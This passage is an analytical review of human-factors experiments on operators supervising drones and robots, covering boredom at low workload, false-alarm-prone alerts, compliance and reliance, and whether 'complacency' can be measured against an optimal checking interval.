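The mission required operators to be busy for only 1.87% of the time, but on average they were busy for 11.4% of it. They spent the additional time on work that nobody had asked for, such as extra searches and replanning. Although the groups had different amounts of required work, the total share of time they were busy did not differ significantly. When so little work was required, the operators largely set their own workload.

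Hart used the recordings to classify how participants spent their time:

| State of attention | What the participant was doing | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Watching or using the mission display and doing nothing else | 34% |
| Divided | Watching the display while eating, talking or playing a game on the same screen | 22% |
| Distracted | Not looking at the display at all | 44% |

The most common distractions were solitary activities such as reading, homework, email and phone use. Directed attention declined from the first hour to the third and then levelled off. These figures may understate inattention because they come from camera recordings, in which a participant whose mind wandered while looking at the map would have counted as fully attentive.

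*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), evidently about the same experiment, reports that reaction times to system-generated events "generally decreased" over the four hours. Taken literally, this means that participants became faster, although one would expect them to slow down as their attention declined. Practice could explain it, if they learned what to do with each event while they watched less. But the sentence pairs the decrease in reaction times with the decline in attention as though both were losses, so the literal reading is uncertain. In any case, it does not support the claim that responses slowed as boredom set in.

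### Distracted operators who still did well

The participant with the best score was the most attentive of the eight top performers, spending 75% of her time in directed attention and 12% distracted. The runner-up, who did almost as well, spent about two hours in a political debate with another participant. He had his back to the screen for much of it but turned round to check his mission about 42 times an hour. Two others in the top eight were distracted for roughly 70% of the session.

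(The published figures for the runner-up disagree. Hart's table has him distracted for 37% of the time, while Mastracchio and colleagues give almost one-third. They also write that four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, but Hart's table shows three.)

Neglect time helps explain the runner-up's success. The vehicles moved slowly and could run unattended for long periods, so an operator who checked them every minute and a half would rarely be very late. With vehicles that needed help every 20 seconds, the same operator would often respond far too late. How long an operator can safely look away depends on how long the vehicles and messages can wait, and the total time spent distracted is a poor guide to that.

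Performance at low workload varied widely. More than a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets, but five destroyed neither. Scores varied more than in the earlier ten-minute mission, and both the best and the worst came at low workload. Hart takes this as evidence against a simple curve on which performance always drops when workload is very low. But the missions also differed in length, speed and number of targets, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of workload.

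Busier participants did handle chat messages worse in some ways. Higher total utilisation went with less accurate answers to the command centre's questions (a correlation of −.498), and higher required utilisation went with slower answers (.502). But participants were busy for only about a tenth of the time, so they are very unlikely to have been overloaded in the ordinary sense. Hart suggests that mental capacity shrinks when demand is low, so even light work can fill it.

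A more mundane explanation for the slow replies is that the time participants spent on required events, including reading and answering chat, counted towards their required utilisation, so answering slowly could itself make someone register as busier. This explains the errors less easily. They may have come from participants absorbed in the extra searches and replanning they had given themselves.

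Another of Hart's results fits that interpretation. The better participants did at destroying hostile targets, the slower and less accurate they tended to be when a chat message told them to search a particular place. Hart concludes that these participants concentrated on the targets and neglected the requested searches. The missile controllers who put chat first had the opposite priorities, even though they had far less time to spare. The correlations were moderate (about .4 in size), and Hart tested many, so some may have arisen by chance.

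A follow-up suggests that the effects of boredom also depend on the people being tested. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine MIT students each complete two four-hour OPS-USERS missions, one of them with periodic chimes meant to draw attention back to the screen. The required workload was again about 2%, but the students were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in Hart's experiment. The chimes made no significant difference to their attention. Most of the students also scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they became bored.

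The students became less attentive in their second session, when directed attention averaged 58%. Several explained afterwards that they now knew the system better and could watch it less while still feeling that the mission was going well. This resembles the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model more than boredom. Trust and low workload can produce the same behaviour, and a recording of where someone looked does not show which was the cause.

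More recent research on drone control has examined changes in workload as well as its level. Participants at a simulated command post had one main task and three secondary tasks. Their workload stayed low, stayed high, or rose from low to high either gradually or suddenly. They responded faster and more accurately when workload changed than when it stayed low or stayed high. Average utilisation over a mission would not show this effect, so two operators with the same average could differ in how promptly they answered a message.

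## The view that operators discount alerts that are often wrong

People respond slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that has often been false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Suppose an engine warning sounds five times, and each time the operator leaves the map to check the drone's gauges and finds them normal. When the warning sounds a sixth time, the operator finishes another task first, and by then the engine has failed.

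On this view, operators learn from an alert's record how much attention it deserves. After five false warnings in a row, an operator has reason to doubt the sixth, and could spend the time needed to check it on supervising the other vehicles. Ignoring a poor alarm may then be sensible, even if it sometimes turns out badly. Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts, which strengthens the case for this view.

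### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

An engine alert might sound whenever vibration passes a set threshold. An alert during a real problem is a hit, silence during one is a miss, and an alert when nothing is wrong is a false alarm. Healthy engines sometimes vibrate and failing ones sometimes run smoothly, so no threshold avoids both misses and false alarms.

Suppose a mission consists of 1,000 short intervals and the engine has a real problem in 10 of them. The alert catches 95% of problems and sounds falsely in 5% of the 990 quiet intervals. It therefore gives 9.5 hits and 49.5 false alarms on average, or 59 alerts in all, of which only 16% are real. In general, if b is the share of intervals with a problem (the base rate), H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate:

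P(problem given an alert) = H × b / (H × b + F × (1 − b))

The alert is right in 95% of intervals, but about five out of six of its alerts are false because problems are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 intervals had a problem, about 68% of the alerts would be correct. Supervising more vehicles doesn't change the share of alerts that are correct, which stays at 16%, but it does increase the number of interruptions. Five such drones would produce about 295 alerts, of which about 248 would be false.

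A designer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system will then miss more problems. The table shows three settings for the same sensor, assuming its readings follow bell curves of equal width with and without a problem.

| Threshold | Problems caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 166 | 6% |
| Middle | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| High | 8.0 | 7 | 53% |

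Designers have generally preferred low thresholds, which makes sense if missing an engine failure is far worse than making an unnecessary check. But the threshold also affects how the operator responds. If 166 false alarms led an operator to ignore half of all alerts, the operator would deal with only about five of the ten problems at the low setting, compared with eight at the high setting if they answered every alert.

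### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, argued in 2001 that people depend on an alert in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alert sounds. Reliance means not checking or acting while no alert sounds.

False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because they make operators less likely to believe each alert. They give operators little reason to doubt the alert when it is silent, since an alert that sounds too readily will seldom stay silent during a real problem. Misses should mainly reduce reliance. An operator who knows that the alert misses problems has to keep checking the gauges, which takes attention from other tasks, but can still believe the alert when it sounds.

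The distinction between reliance and compliance also resolves an apparent conflict with the trust account, in which people neglect their instruments because the automation is good. The trust account concerns high reliance, while the cry-wolf effect is low compliance. If an alert catches nearly every problem but often gives false alarms, the same operator could stop checking the gauges and also respond slowly to the alert.

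### Tests in drone simulations

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested Meyer's distinction in two experiments. Participants flew a simulated drone through mission legs, searched for targets and monitored four gauges for system failures, aided by an imperfect auditory alert. When the alert missed more failures, participants did worse at the search, as one would expect if they were watching the gauges instead. When it gave more false alarms, they responded less well to system failures.

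Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) partly repeated this work and added eye-tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Each of 39 student pilots flew one drone. The pilots inspected assigned targets, looked for camouflaged ones on the way, and had 30 seconds to report each of ten system failures. One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had alerts with a nominal reliability of 60%. One group's alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. In the table, "busy" means the failure came while the pilot was inspecting a target.

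| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

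The third row fits Meyer's account of compliance very well. Busy pilots whose alert mostly missed failures looked at the gauges as quickly as those with a perfect alert, while pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms took about four times as long. The fourth row fits his account of reliance because misses made pilots watch the gauges most. The differences in the last row were marginally significant.

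(Pilots without an alert apparently responded several seconds before they first looked at the gauges, which is impossible. The two rows may cover different sets of failures. This also makes the researchers' estimate that pilots spent a further 7.5 seconds checking the gauges after a false-alarm-prone alert rather uncertain.)

When the pilots were not busy, all four groups detected every failure, and those with the false-alarm-prone alert responded in three seconds. Discounting therefore explains these results only in combination with workload. Pilots seem to have given the alert lower priority because of its poor record, which made little difference when they had few other tasks.

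The pilots also had very little experience with the alert to learn from. They heard only three false alarms, and at least two-thirds of the alerts they heard were real, a much better record than in the base-rate example. But the researchers had told them that the alert was imperfect and which kind of error it mostly made. Being told this may have slowed their responses more than their experience did. In service, new operators could likewise hear from colleagues that an alert is unreliable before they hear a false alarm themselves.

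### False alarms reduce reliance too

The pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect alert, even when no alert was sounding. Meyer's distinction does not explain this, because the alert missed only one failure. The result was suggestive at best, since each group had about ten pilots, and fewer in some analyses.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a more sensitive test with 32 students and no drone. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball centred while checking a gauge against a changing safe range. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 test trials. The false-alarm-prone alert sounded in all 40 of those trials and in 32 of the other 40. The miss-prone alert sounded in only eight of the 40 out-of-range trials and never falsely. In each trial, the researchers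 measured how well students kept the ball centred before the gauge went out of range or an alert sounded, when a student who relied on the alert should have ignored the gauge.

Tracking error in this period averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone alert and 182 with the miss-prone one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Together, the two groups tracked worse than students with no alert. False alarms also slowed responses to true alerts, but misses did not. Students responded in 1.69 seconds with the false-alarm-prone alert, compared with 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone alert and 0.41 seconds with a perfect one.

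These students seldom ignored a true alert, though. Those with the false-alarm-prone alert still reported a failure on 93% of the trials in which it correctly sounded, and they wrongly agreed with 35% of its false alarms. They seem to have checked the gauge first and usually reached the right answer. With a single gauge on the same screen, discounting the alert delayed them by about a second. If an operator had to find the right one of five vehicles and open its status page, checking could take much longer.

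Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons why false alarms reduce reliance:

- People notice false alarms more than misses, so false alarms may lead them to distrust the alert as a whole.
- Operators may look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alert faster. If so, it didn't work, because their decisions took longer.
- The false-alarm-prone alert sounded 72 times and the miss-prone one only eight, so the sounds may simply have been more disruptive. But tracking was already worse before the alert in each trial, so the disruption would have had to carry over from earlier trials.

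Other experiments found similar problems. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) had automation look for military targets alongside the operator of a simulated drone. Dixon and colleagues, summarizing what appears to be the same experiment, report that the automation's false alarms disrupted the operator's other work at least as much as its misses did. They report similar effects from an experiment by Levinthal and Wickens that compared people supervising two drones with people supervising four, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to flying one aircraft. Colcombe's doctoral dissertation on alerts for a conflict-detection task also found that a higher false-alarm rate made people worse at tracking and at remembering information, and that auditory alerts tended to pull attention away from the other task.

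### Robot operators who respond differently to the same record

In research on robot supervision by Jessie Chen and others at the US Army Research Laboratory, people who had the same alert treated it quite differently, which suggests that operators don't simply learn from an alert's record.

Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, had 24 students work as both a vehicle's gunner and a ground robot's operator. As gunners, they had to find ten enemies and ten civilians along a 15-minute route. They also looked for targets with the robot and answered a spoken question every 33 seconds. An aid indicated the direction of enemies, never civilians, with an icon and a vibrating belt. For half the students, the aid pointed out all ten enemies and gave eight false alarms. For the rest, it pointed out only two enemies and gave no false alarms. Both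 versions counted as 60% reliable.

The students had filled in a questionnaire on attentional control, the ability to focus attention and switch it between tasks. Those who rated theirs low found more enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid, and those who rated theirs high found more with the miss-prone aid. Chen and Terrence conclude that the low scorers followed the false-alarm-prone aid's cues and did about as well as people in an earlier experiment with a perfect aid, while the high scorers apparently disregarded many of them. With the miss-prone aid, the high scorers looked for enemies on their own, while the low scorers waited for cues that usually didn't come.

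The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the aid. A better explanation may be that people who switch easily between tasks can look for enemies themselves with less effort, while those who find switching hard have more reason to accept the cues without checking. The high scorers' scepticism did not help them in this experiment. More than half of the cues were real and the aid missed no enemies, so following every cue would have led them to all ten.

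Only 12 students used each aid, so the high- and low-scoring groups were very small. The questionnaire also measured students' beliefs about their attention, and it had only weakly predicted multitasking in the laboratory's earlier experiments.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Chen, Barnes and Kenny, tested a task closer to supervising a fleet. Participants managed four ground robots with help from RoboLeader, an automated assistant whose recommendations were 60% or 90% reliable and prone either to false alarms or to misses. The type of error affected how well participants found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. Participants' attentional control mattered more for the secondary tasks, communication and gauge monitoring, than for finding targets and editing routes. Some operators may therefore neglect a secondary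 channel while doing their main task about as well as anyone else.

### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people with a diagnostic aid did worse than people with no aid when the aid's reliability was below about 70%. The busy pilots in the 2005 experiment fit this pattern, as those with either of the alerts that were 60% reliable detected far fewer failures than pilots with no alert.

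Discounting can't fully explain why pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert detected only 42% of failures when busy, while pilots without an alert detected 92%. Operators who ignored a bad alert completely and watched the gauges themselves should do about as well as operators who never had one. Since these pilots did worse, the alert must have been distracting them, or they must still have been waiting for it to some extent.

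The 70% figure also has limited use as a design rule, because reliability here usually means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, which depends heavily on the base rate. In the base-rate example, the aid is 95% reliable by this measure even though most of its alerts are false, and an aid that never sounded an alert would be 99% reliable. Problems were far more common in these experiments than in that example, and occurred in half of the trials in Dixon and colleagues' experiment.

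A single reliability figure also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. In that experiment, the false-alarm-prone alert and the miss-prone alert were both nominally 60% reliable, but only the false-alarm-prone one made students significantly worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alert. An aid's value also depends on how hard the job is without it. An operator who has no time to look at the gauges of 15 drones might do better with a 60% reliable aid than with no aid, even if someone watching one gauge would not.

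### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

An operator who wants to lose as little as possible should ignore an alert when

p × C < I

where p is the probability that the problem is real, C is the cost of leaving a real problem alone, and I is the cost of the interruption. If p is 16% and responding takes 20 seconds from equally useful work, ignoring the alert is reasonable only if a neglected problem would cost less than about two minutes of such work. A small departure from the planned route might qualify, but an engine failure that could destroy the drone would not.

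An interruption is more disruptive when the operator is busy, so an alert worth answering in a quiet period may not be worth answering in a busy one. This could be why the pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert were slow only when they were inspecting targets. Their priorities were also defensible, because flying to the assigned targets and reporting on them was their main task, and their performance on it hardly suffered in any group. But one look at the gauges takes very little time, and these pilots missed more than half of the failures that occurred when they were busy, so they probably did not strike the best balance.

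The risk of missing a real problem also grows with each alert ignored. If each alert has a 16% chance of being real, independently of the others, an operator who ignores ten of them has about an 83% chance of having ignored at least one real problem. Each decision feels safe because usually nothing happens when an operator ignores a single alert. Operators must also estimate from experience how likely an alert is to be real, which is hard when it sounds once a month and they have heard only a few false alarms.

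### Neglect of channels with a good record

Discounting explains little when operators neglect a channel that has been reliable. In Hart's four-hour mission, for example, the operators who were best at hunting targets tended to neglect search requests. These requests were genuine orders from command, and the operators had no obvious reason to disbelieve them.

A defender of the account might argue that operators learn whether a message is worth reading as well as whether it is true. If most reports in a chat window are accurate but routine, operators might learn that reading them seldom changes what they do. The replanning prompts in OPS-USERS could have had a similar effect if the new schedules made no visible difference to the mission. This is plausible, and it fits the formula if p stands for the chance that a message matters. But it makes the account much harder to test, because almost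 any neglected channel can be described as low in value afterwards. A researcher would have to measure what the messages were worth to the operator before seeing which ones the operator ignored.

In the convoy experiments, RoboLeader was wrong about a third of the time. If operators discount sources that are often wrong, they should have grown wary of its proposals and paid close attention to command's messages. An operator who accepted a bad detour did the opposite of what this view predicts.

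## Whether complacency explains the failure or only names it

Suppose an operator discovers that a drone has been off its route for ten minutes. An investigator who learns that the drone had flown without a fault for months might call the operator complacent. Complacency would explain the delay only if the operator had been checking the drone too rarely. The delay alone doesn't show this, because someone who checks at sensible intervals will also find some failures late.

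Neville Moray, who studied how people monitor instruments, objected that nobody can prove complacency without first specifying how often an ideal operator would look. He made the argument with Toshiyuki Inagaki in *Attention and complacency* (2000) and again on his own in 2003. Bagheri and Jamieson summarise it in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Complacency means looking too rarely, and even an ideal operator misses some signals, so a missed signal doesn't prove complacency. Moray called operators who look less often than the ideal "complacent", those who look more often "sceptical", and those who get it about right "eutectic".

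Many experimenters have skipped this step and inferred complacency from missed or slowly detected failures. Merritt and colleagues point out that this is somewhat circular, because it defines complacency partly by the outcome that complacency is supposed to explain.

### How often should an operator check?

The best interval between checks balances the effort of checking against the harm from undetected failures. In an illustration far simpler than a real console, both can be measured as lost time. Let c be the time one check takes, r the rate at which failures occur, and L the time lost for each unit of time a failure goes undetected.

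An operator who checks every T seconds pays c/T per second for checking. A failure can begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 before the operator finds it, and it costs L × T/2. With failures occurring at rate r, the total cost per second is:

cost = c/T + rLT/2

Checking less often reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

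−c/T² + rL/2 = 0, so T = √(2c/(rL))

Suppose a check takes 3 seconds, each second of undetected failure wastes one second of useful work, and there is one failure per hour. The best interval between checks is √(2 × 3 × 3,600), or 147 seconds. With one failure per 100 hours, it rises to about 24 minutes. An operator who followed this rule would then take about 12 minutes on average to notice a failure, and sometimes up to 24.

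| Cost of a check | Failures | Loss per second undetected | Best interval | Average time to notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 per hour | 1 s | 147 s | 73 s |
| 12 s | 1 per hour | 1 s | 294 s | 147 s |
| 3 s | 1 per 100 hours | 1 s | 24 min | 12 min |
| 3 s | 1 per 100 hours | 100 s | 147 s | 73 s |

Workload enters the formula through c, because looking away from other tasks does more harm when they are urgent. Trust enters through the operator's estimate of r. An operator who correctly believes that failures are rare should check rarely, but one who underestimates the failure rate by a factor of four will check half as often as they should.

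Even that mistake adds fairly little time. With one failure per hour, checks and delays add up to 147 seconds an hour at the best interval and 184 seconds at twice that interval, an increase of 25%. So a finding that operators check somewhat less often than the optimum may not matter much.

Looking away much of the time can also be close to optimal. The runner-up in Hart's four-hour mission checked his screen about every 86 seconds. If a check takes 3 seconds and a second of delay is as bad as a second spent checking, that interval is optimal when something needs attention about every 20 minutes, which is within the range of intervals between the planner's requests for input. Both values are guesses, but if they are right, a man who looked complacent on camera was checking about as often as he should.

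### Is "complacency" a folk label?

Moray's objection does not rule out that some operators really are complacent. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, doubt that complacency belongs in science at all. They call it a folk model, roughly an everyday explanation presented as science, and criticize such models on three grounds. A folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into things researchers can measure. No observation could prove it false. People also apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

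Accident reports give some support to the first and third charges. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, describes a near miss close to Doncaster in 2015, in which a team of railway workers walked back along a line that was open to trains. The workers all agreed that complacency was a factor. They had walked back the same way earlier that day without incident and assumed that it would be safe again. That assumption explains why they did it, and the word "complacency" adds little except a judgement. The case also involved no automation, although most experiments on complacency study people monitoring automated systems. In one set of records going back to 2005, investigators had listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers.

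Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki, who wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They thought this undesirable because the fault may lie in the design of the system. Each check takes more effort for an operator who has to open a separate page for each of five vehicles than for one who can see them all at once, so under the formula the first operator should check less often.

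Aerossurance describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to replace "complacent" with two terms, one for people who do not perceive a risk and one for people who perceive it and tolerate it. In the formula, the first group has too low a value for r or L, while the second has the right values but accepts a higher total cost. The distinction is useful to an investigator because better information might help the first group but probably not the second.

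*Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2008) defends the three concepts in its title against Dekker, Hollnagel and David Woods, who had criticised them as folk models in two papers. Parasuraman and his colleagues cite a large body of experiments and argue that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, with computer models as a further aid. They also argue that the concepts are distinct from performance. For example, two operators may answer messages equally fast while one has capacity to spare and the other is at the limit, and a measure of workload could predict which of them will fail when a sixth vehicle arrives. Such predictions can turn out wrong, so on this view the concepts are falsifiable.

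This is a good answer for workload, but complacency is not among the three concepts. Measuring trust separately from performance doesn't show that an operator who trusts the automation checks it too little. To defend complacency in the same way, researchers would need a measure of checking that doesn't depend on whether the operator missed anything, and a standard for how much checking is enough.

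Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, list complacency with workload, trust and boredom among the "hidden states" that engineers use to model operators. They concede that many of these states are controversial and hard to define precisely or measure directly, but find them useful for designing and testing systems. This defends the concept only as far as the models predict something. The connectionist model of complacency gives the concept some support, because it reproduced the effects of task complexity and variable reliability when it could have failed to.

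Dekker and Hollnagel would prefer researchers to study characteristics of performance and spend less effort inferring states of mind. The time between looks at a gauge is such a characteristic, so both sides should be able to accept it as evidence. But the two sides disagree about more than measurement. In the later paper *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to the widely shared view of people as components of work systems. A formula for the best checking interval treats the operator as just such a component.

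### Checking compared with a norm

Bagheri and Jamieson made the comparison that Moray had asked for. They repeated the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh with 24 people and added eye-tracking. Participants had to steer, manage fuel and back up an automated system that was supposed to reset any of four engine gauges showing a malfunction. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The automation corrected 14 at high reliability and nine at low reliability, leaving two or seven for the participant to catch. Each uncorrected malfunction stayed on the screen for ten seconds, and participants never found out if they had missed it.

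To calculate the optimum, the researchers ran a small pilot study in which people looked at one task at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome. For each task, this gave a curve relating how often people looked to a score for how badly they did. The researchers then searched for the division of attention that minimised the sum of the three scores, assuming one look per second. The optimum was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

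People with constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges significantly less than the other groups. They fell significantly short of the optimum for that task, while those with variable automation did not. They also detected the smallest share of failures. So far this looks like complacency by Moray's criterion.

Bagheri and Jamieson argue that the group's lapse in monitoring was not complacency, because complacency should develop with long exposure to reliable automation, and this lapse shrank with exposure. The group's monitoring got worse over the first three blocks and then improved. By the eighth block it was comparable to that of the other groups and moving towards the optimum.

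A defender of the concept could argue that the early decline is evidence of complacency, and that it came at about the same stage as in the 1993 experiment. The later recovery could reflect the second feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which people who discover a failure start checking more. It could equally reflect practice, if steering became easier and left more time to check the gauges. The eye movements don't distinguish between these possibilities.

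Detection also stayed significantly worse in this group even though its checking recovered. With two failures per block and about six people in the group, each block gave only about 12 chances to detect a failure, so the figures for single blocks are rough. If the difference is real, some participants looked at the gauges and still missed failures, which a norm for how often to look cannot explain.

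The norm depends on how missed failures are weighted. Bagheri and Jamieson measured loss by the percentage of failures missed, because the experimenters had told participants that the three tasks were equally important. Missing both failures in a high-reliability block therefore counted as much as missing all seven in a low-reliability block, so each of the two counted three and a half times as much as each of the seven. This is why their optimum hardly changes with reliability, whereas the interval in the square-root formula grows as failures become rarer. If every missed failure had counted the same, people with reliable automation would have had good reason to look less often.

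Bagheri and Jamieson cite an older argument that detecting a signal rewards looking and so encourages more of it. People with reliable automation found something wrong far less often, so they were rewarded less for looking, and they had no way to learn what they had missed. Under those conditions, a person could gradually come to check too little without self-satisfaction or deliberate trust in the machine.

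Participants also could not have reached the optimum, because it assumed that they never took their eyes off the displays, and they had to look down at the keyboard. Bagheri and Jamieson treat it as a reference point rather than a goal. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary from the University of Chichester, argues that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible for people. Comparing the groups with each other is therefore more convincing than comparing them with the optimum, since all of them used the same console and had the same human limits.

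The experiment therefore answers one of Dekker and Hollnagel's charges by showing that researchers can state a version of complacency that observations could contradict. Bagheri and Jamieson believe their own observations did contradict it. But the word may cover more than one cause. A news report from UC Santa Barbara describes an experiment by Schooler and Casner in which pilots missed 25% of the altitude crossings they were supposed to monitor. Some misses happened because other tasks interrupted the pilots. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered, and they admitted to unrelated thoughts up to half the times they were asked. An investigator who saw only the missed crossings could call all of these pilots complacent, but removing the interruptions would not have stopped their minds from wandering.

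### Can a questionnaire identify complacent operators?

If complacency were a stable tendency in a person, it would help explain a late response rather than only describe it. Employers could in principle measure the tendency beforehand and predict who will check too little. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire for this purpose in 1993, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements, for example that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

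Merritt and colleagues report that in many studies such scores correlate with task performance or error detection. These outcomes have the weakness Moray identified, because a missed error doesn't show how often someone looked. The same weakness affects Skitka's finding that students more willing to off-load responsibility missed more events.

The 1993 scale performed poorly in Merritt and colleagues' own survey of 475 people. Its statements had been sorted into four groups based on answers from 139 people, and the new answers did not fit that grouping. In three of the four groups, answers to the statements were no longer consistent enough with one another to measure one thing. (Merritt and colleagues could obtain only 12 of the original 16 statements, and some of these mention outdated technology.) Total scores had almost no correlation (−.08) with how often respondents said they would monitor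 automation in imagined situations, but a much stronger one (.54) with a general tendency to trust machines.

Of the ten statements in the replacement scale, only those about monitoring, such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time," predicted what respondents said they would do. People who agreed more with these statements said they would monitor less (a correlation of −.38). The abstract gives the correlation as −.42, but the results section reports that figure as a regression coefficient.

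A correlation of −.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in the answers, and even this may overstate how well the scale predicts behaviour. One statement on the scale is about whether respondents would watch automation carefully when they have a lot to do. In the imagined situations, respondents then suppose that they are very busy and say how often they would monitor, for example, a self-driving car. The same people answered these nearly identical questions in the same sitting. Merritt and colleagues recommend eye-tracking studies to find out whether the scale predicts actual behaviour.

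### What would settle it for a chat window

The square-root formula applies to a chat window only if the operator has to look at it to find out whether a message has arrived. If each message comes with a sound, the operator doesn't need to check the window for new ones, and carrying on with something else after hearing the sound is a problem of compliance or workload.

To judge whether an operator checks a silent message window too rarely, experimenters would have to set the value of messages before the mission and tell participants, for instance by paying them according to a known score. Suppose a look takes 3 seconds and a message that requires action arrives every ten minutes on average. If each second of delay loses one second of useful work, the best interval between looks is 60 seconds. If it loses a quarter of a second, the best interval is two minutes. An operator who looks every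 two minutes is complacent under the first assumption and optimal under the second, so a researcher who chooses the value afterwards can reach either conclusion.

The experimenters would then track participants' eyes and measure the time between looks at the window, including looks when there is nothing new to read. They could test the trust account by varying how reliable the planning software is. More reliable software makes some messages less useful, since a note that the fog has lifted matters only if RoboLeader is about to propose an unnecessary detour. The experimenters would therefore need to recalculate the best interval for each level of reliability. If participants exceeded the best interval by more as the software became more reliable, that would be evidence of complacency. If their intervals stayed close to the best one and grew only when the main task became harder, they would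 be rationing their time sensibly.

Some messages need a different norm. The convoy's operator loses nothing by reading about the fog late, as long as this is before the decision about the detour, so one look shortly before each decision could be enough. The experimenters should count how often the operator looked between the message's arrival and the decision. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used a similar norm for a diagnostic aid when they counted how many readings people opened out of those needed to verify a diagnosis. Experimenters cannot use logs of clicks and replies, like those from OPS-USERS, to count looks at a chat window that is always on the screen, because an operator can read a message there without touching anything.

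## Whether operators miss the message or see it and do not use it

When an operator accepts a detour around fog that has already lifted, the mission log does not show whether the operator missed command's message about the fog or read it but did not use it.

The main explanations place the failure at different steps. If trust in the automation draws attention away from the information needed to check it, the operator will usually not look at the message, or will look without taking it in. A busy operator is likely to notice messages late, put them off or lose track of them. An operator who discounts an unreliable source is likely to notice its messages but decide not to act on them. Knowing which step failed is therefore evidence about which explanation is right, but only weak evidence, because a busy operator can also discount messages and a trusting one can also forget them.

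### Two convoy experiments

Wright and colleagues ran two convoy experiments with participants recruited through a university, and analysed the results of 60 people in each. After about an hour and a half of training, participants had to pass a test on the icons and tasks. They then supervised the convoy for three missions of about 30 minutes each. RoboLeader proposed six detours per mission, two of which were wrong, so each participant judged 18 proposals and should have refused six.

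A message arrived about every 30 seconds, or roughly 60 times per mission. Command addressed some to other units. Another 18 were questions for the participant about the situation, and 12 were updates. Only two of the updates gave a reason to overrule RoboLeader.

In each experiment, 20 participants received RoboLeader's proposals without explanation. Another 20 also saw the reason for each proposal, such as a possible roadside bomb. The remaining 20 saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information behind it. The map in Experiment 1 showed hazards on the original route only. In Experiment 2 it also showed hazards on the detour, and RoboLeader's reasons listed every hazard with the weight it gave each.

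| Experiment and explanation | Wrong proposals accepted, of 6 | Participants who never accepted one | Right proposals refused, of 12 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, none | 3.25 | 10% | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| 1, reason | 1.14 | 45% | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| 1, reason and age | 2.65 | 30% | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 2, none | 1.00 | 45% | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 2, reason | 0.90 | 40% | 3.80 | 1.5 |
| 2, reason and age | 1.50 | 40% | 3.10 | 1.3 |

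In Experiment 1, giving the reason cut wrong acceptances by almost two-thirds, but adding the age of the information reversed most of that reduction. Both differences were statistically significant. Without a reason, six of the 20 participants accepted every wrong proposal they received. In Experiment 2, the explanations made no significant difference to wrong acceptances.

The last column is a rough calculation from the group averages. It shows how well each group told wrong proposals from right ones, regardless of how ready it was to refuse proposals in general:

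d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of wrong proposals that participants refused, F is the share of right proposals that they refused, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means participants could not tell right proposals from wrong ones. In Experiment 1, participants without an explanation refused 46% of the wrong proposals and 7% of the right ones, so d′ = z(H) − z(F) = −0.10 − (−1.47), or about 1.4.

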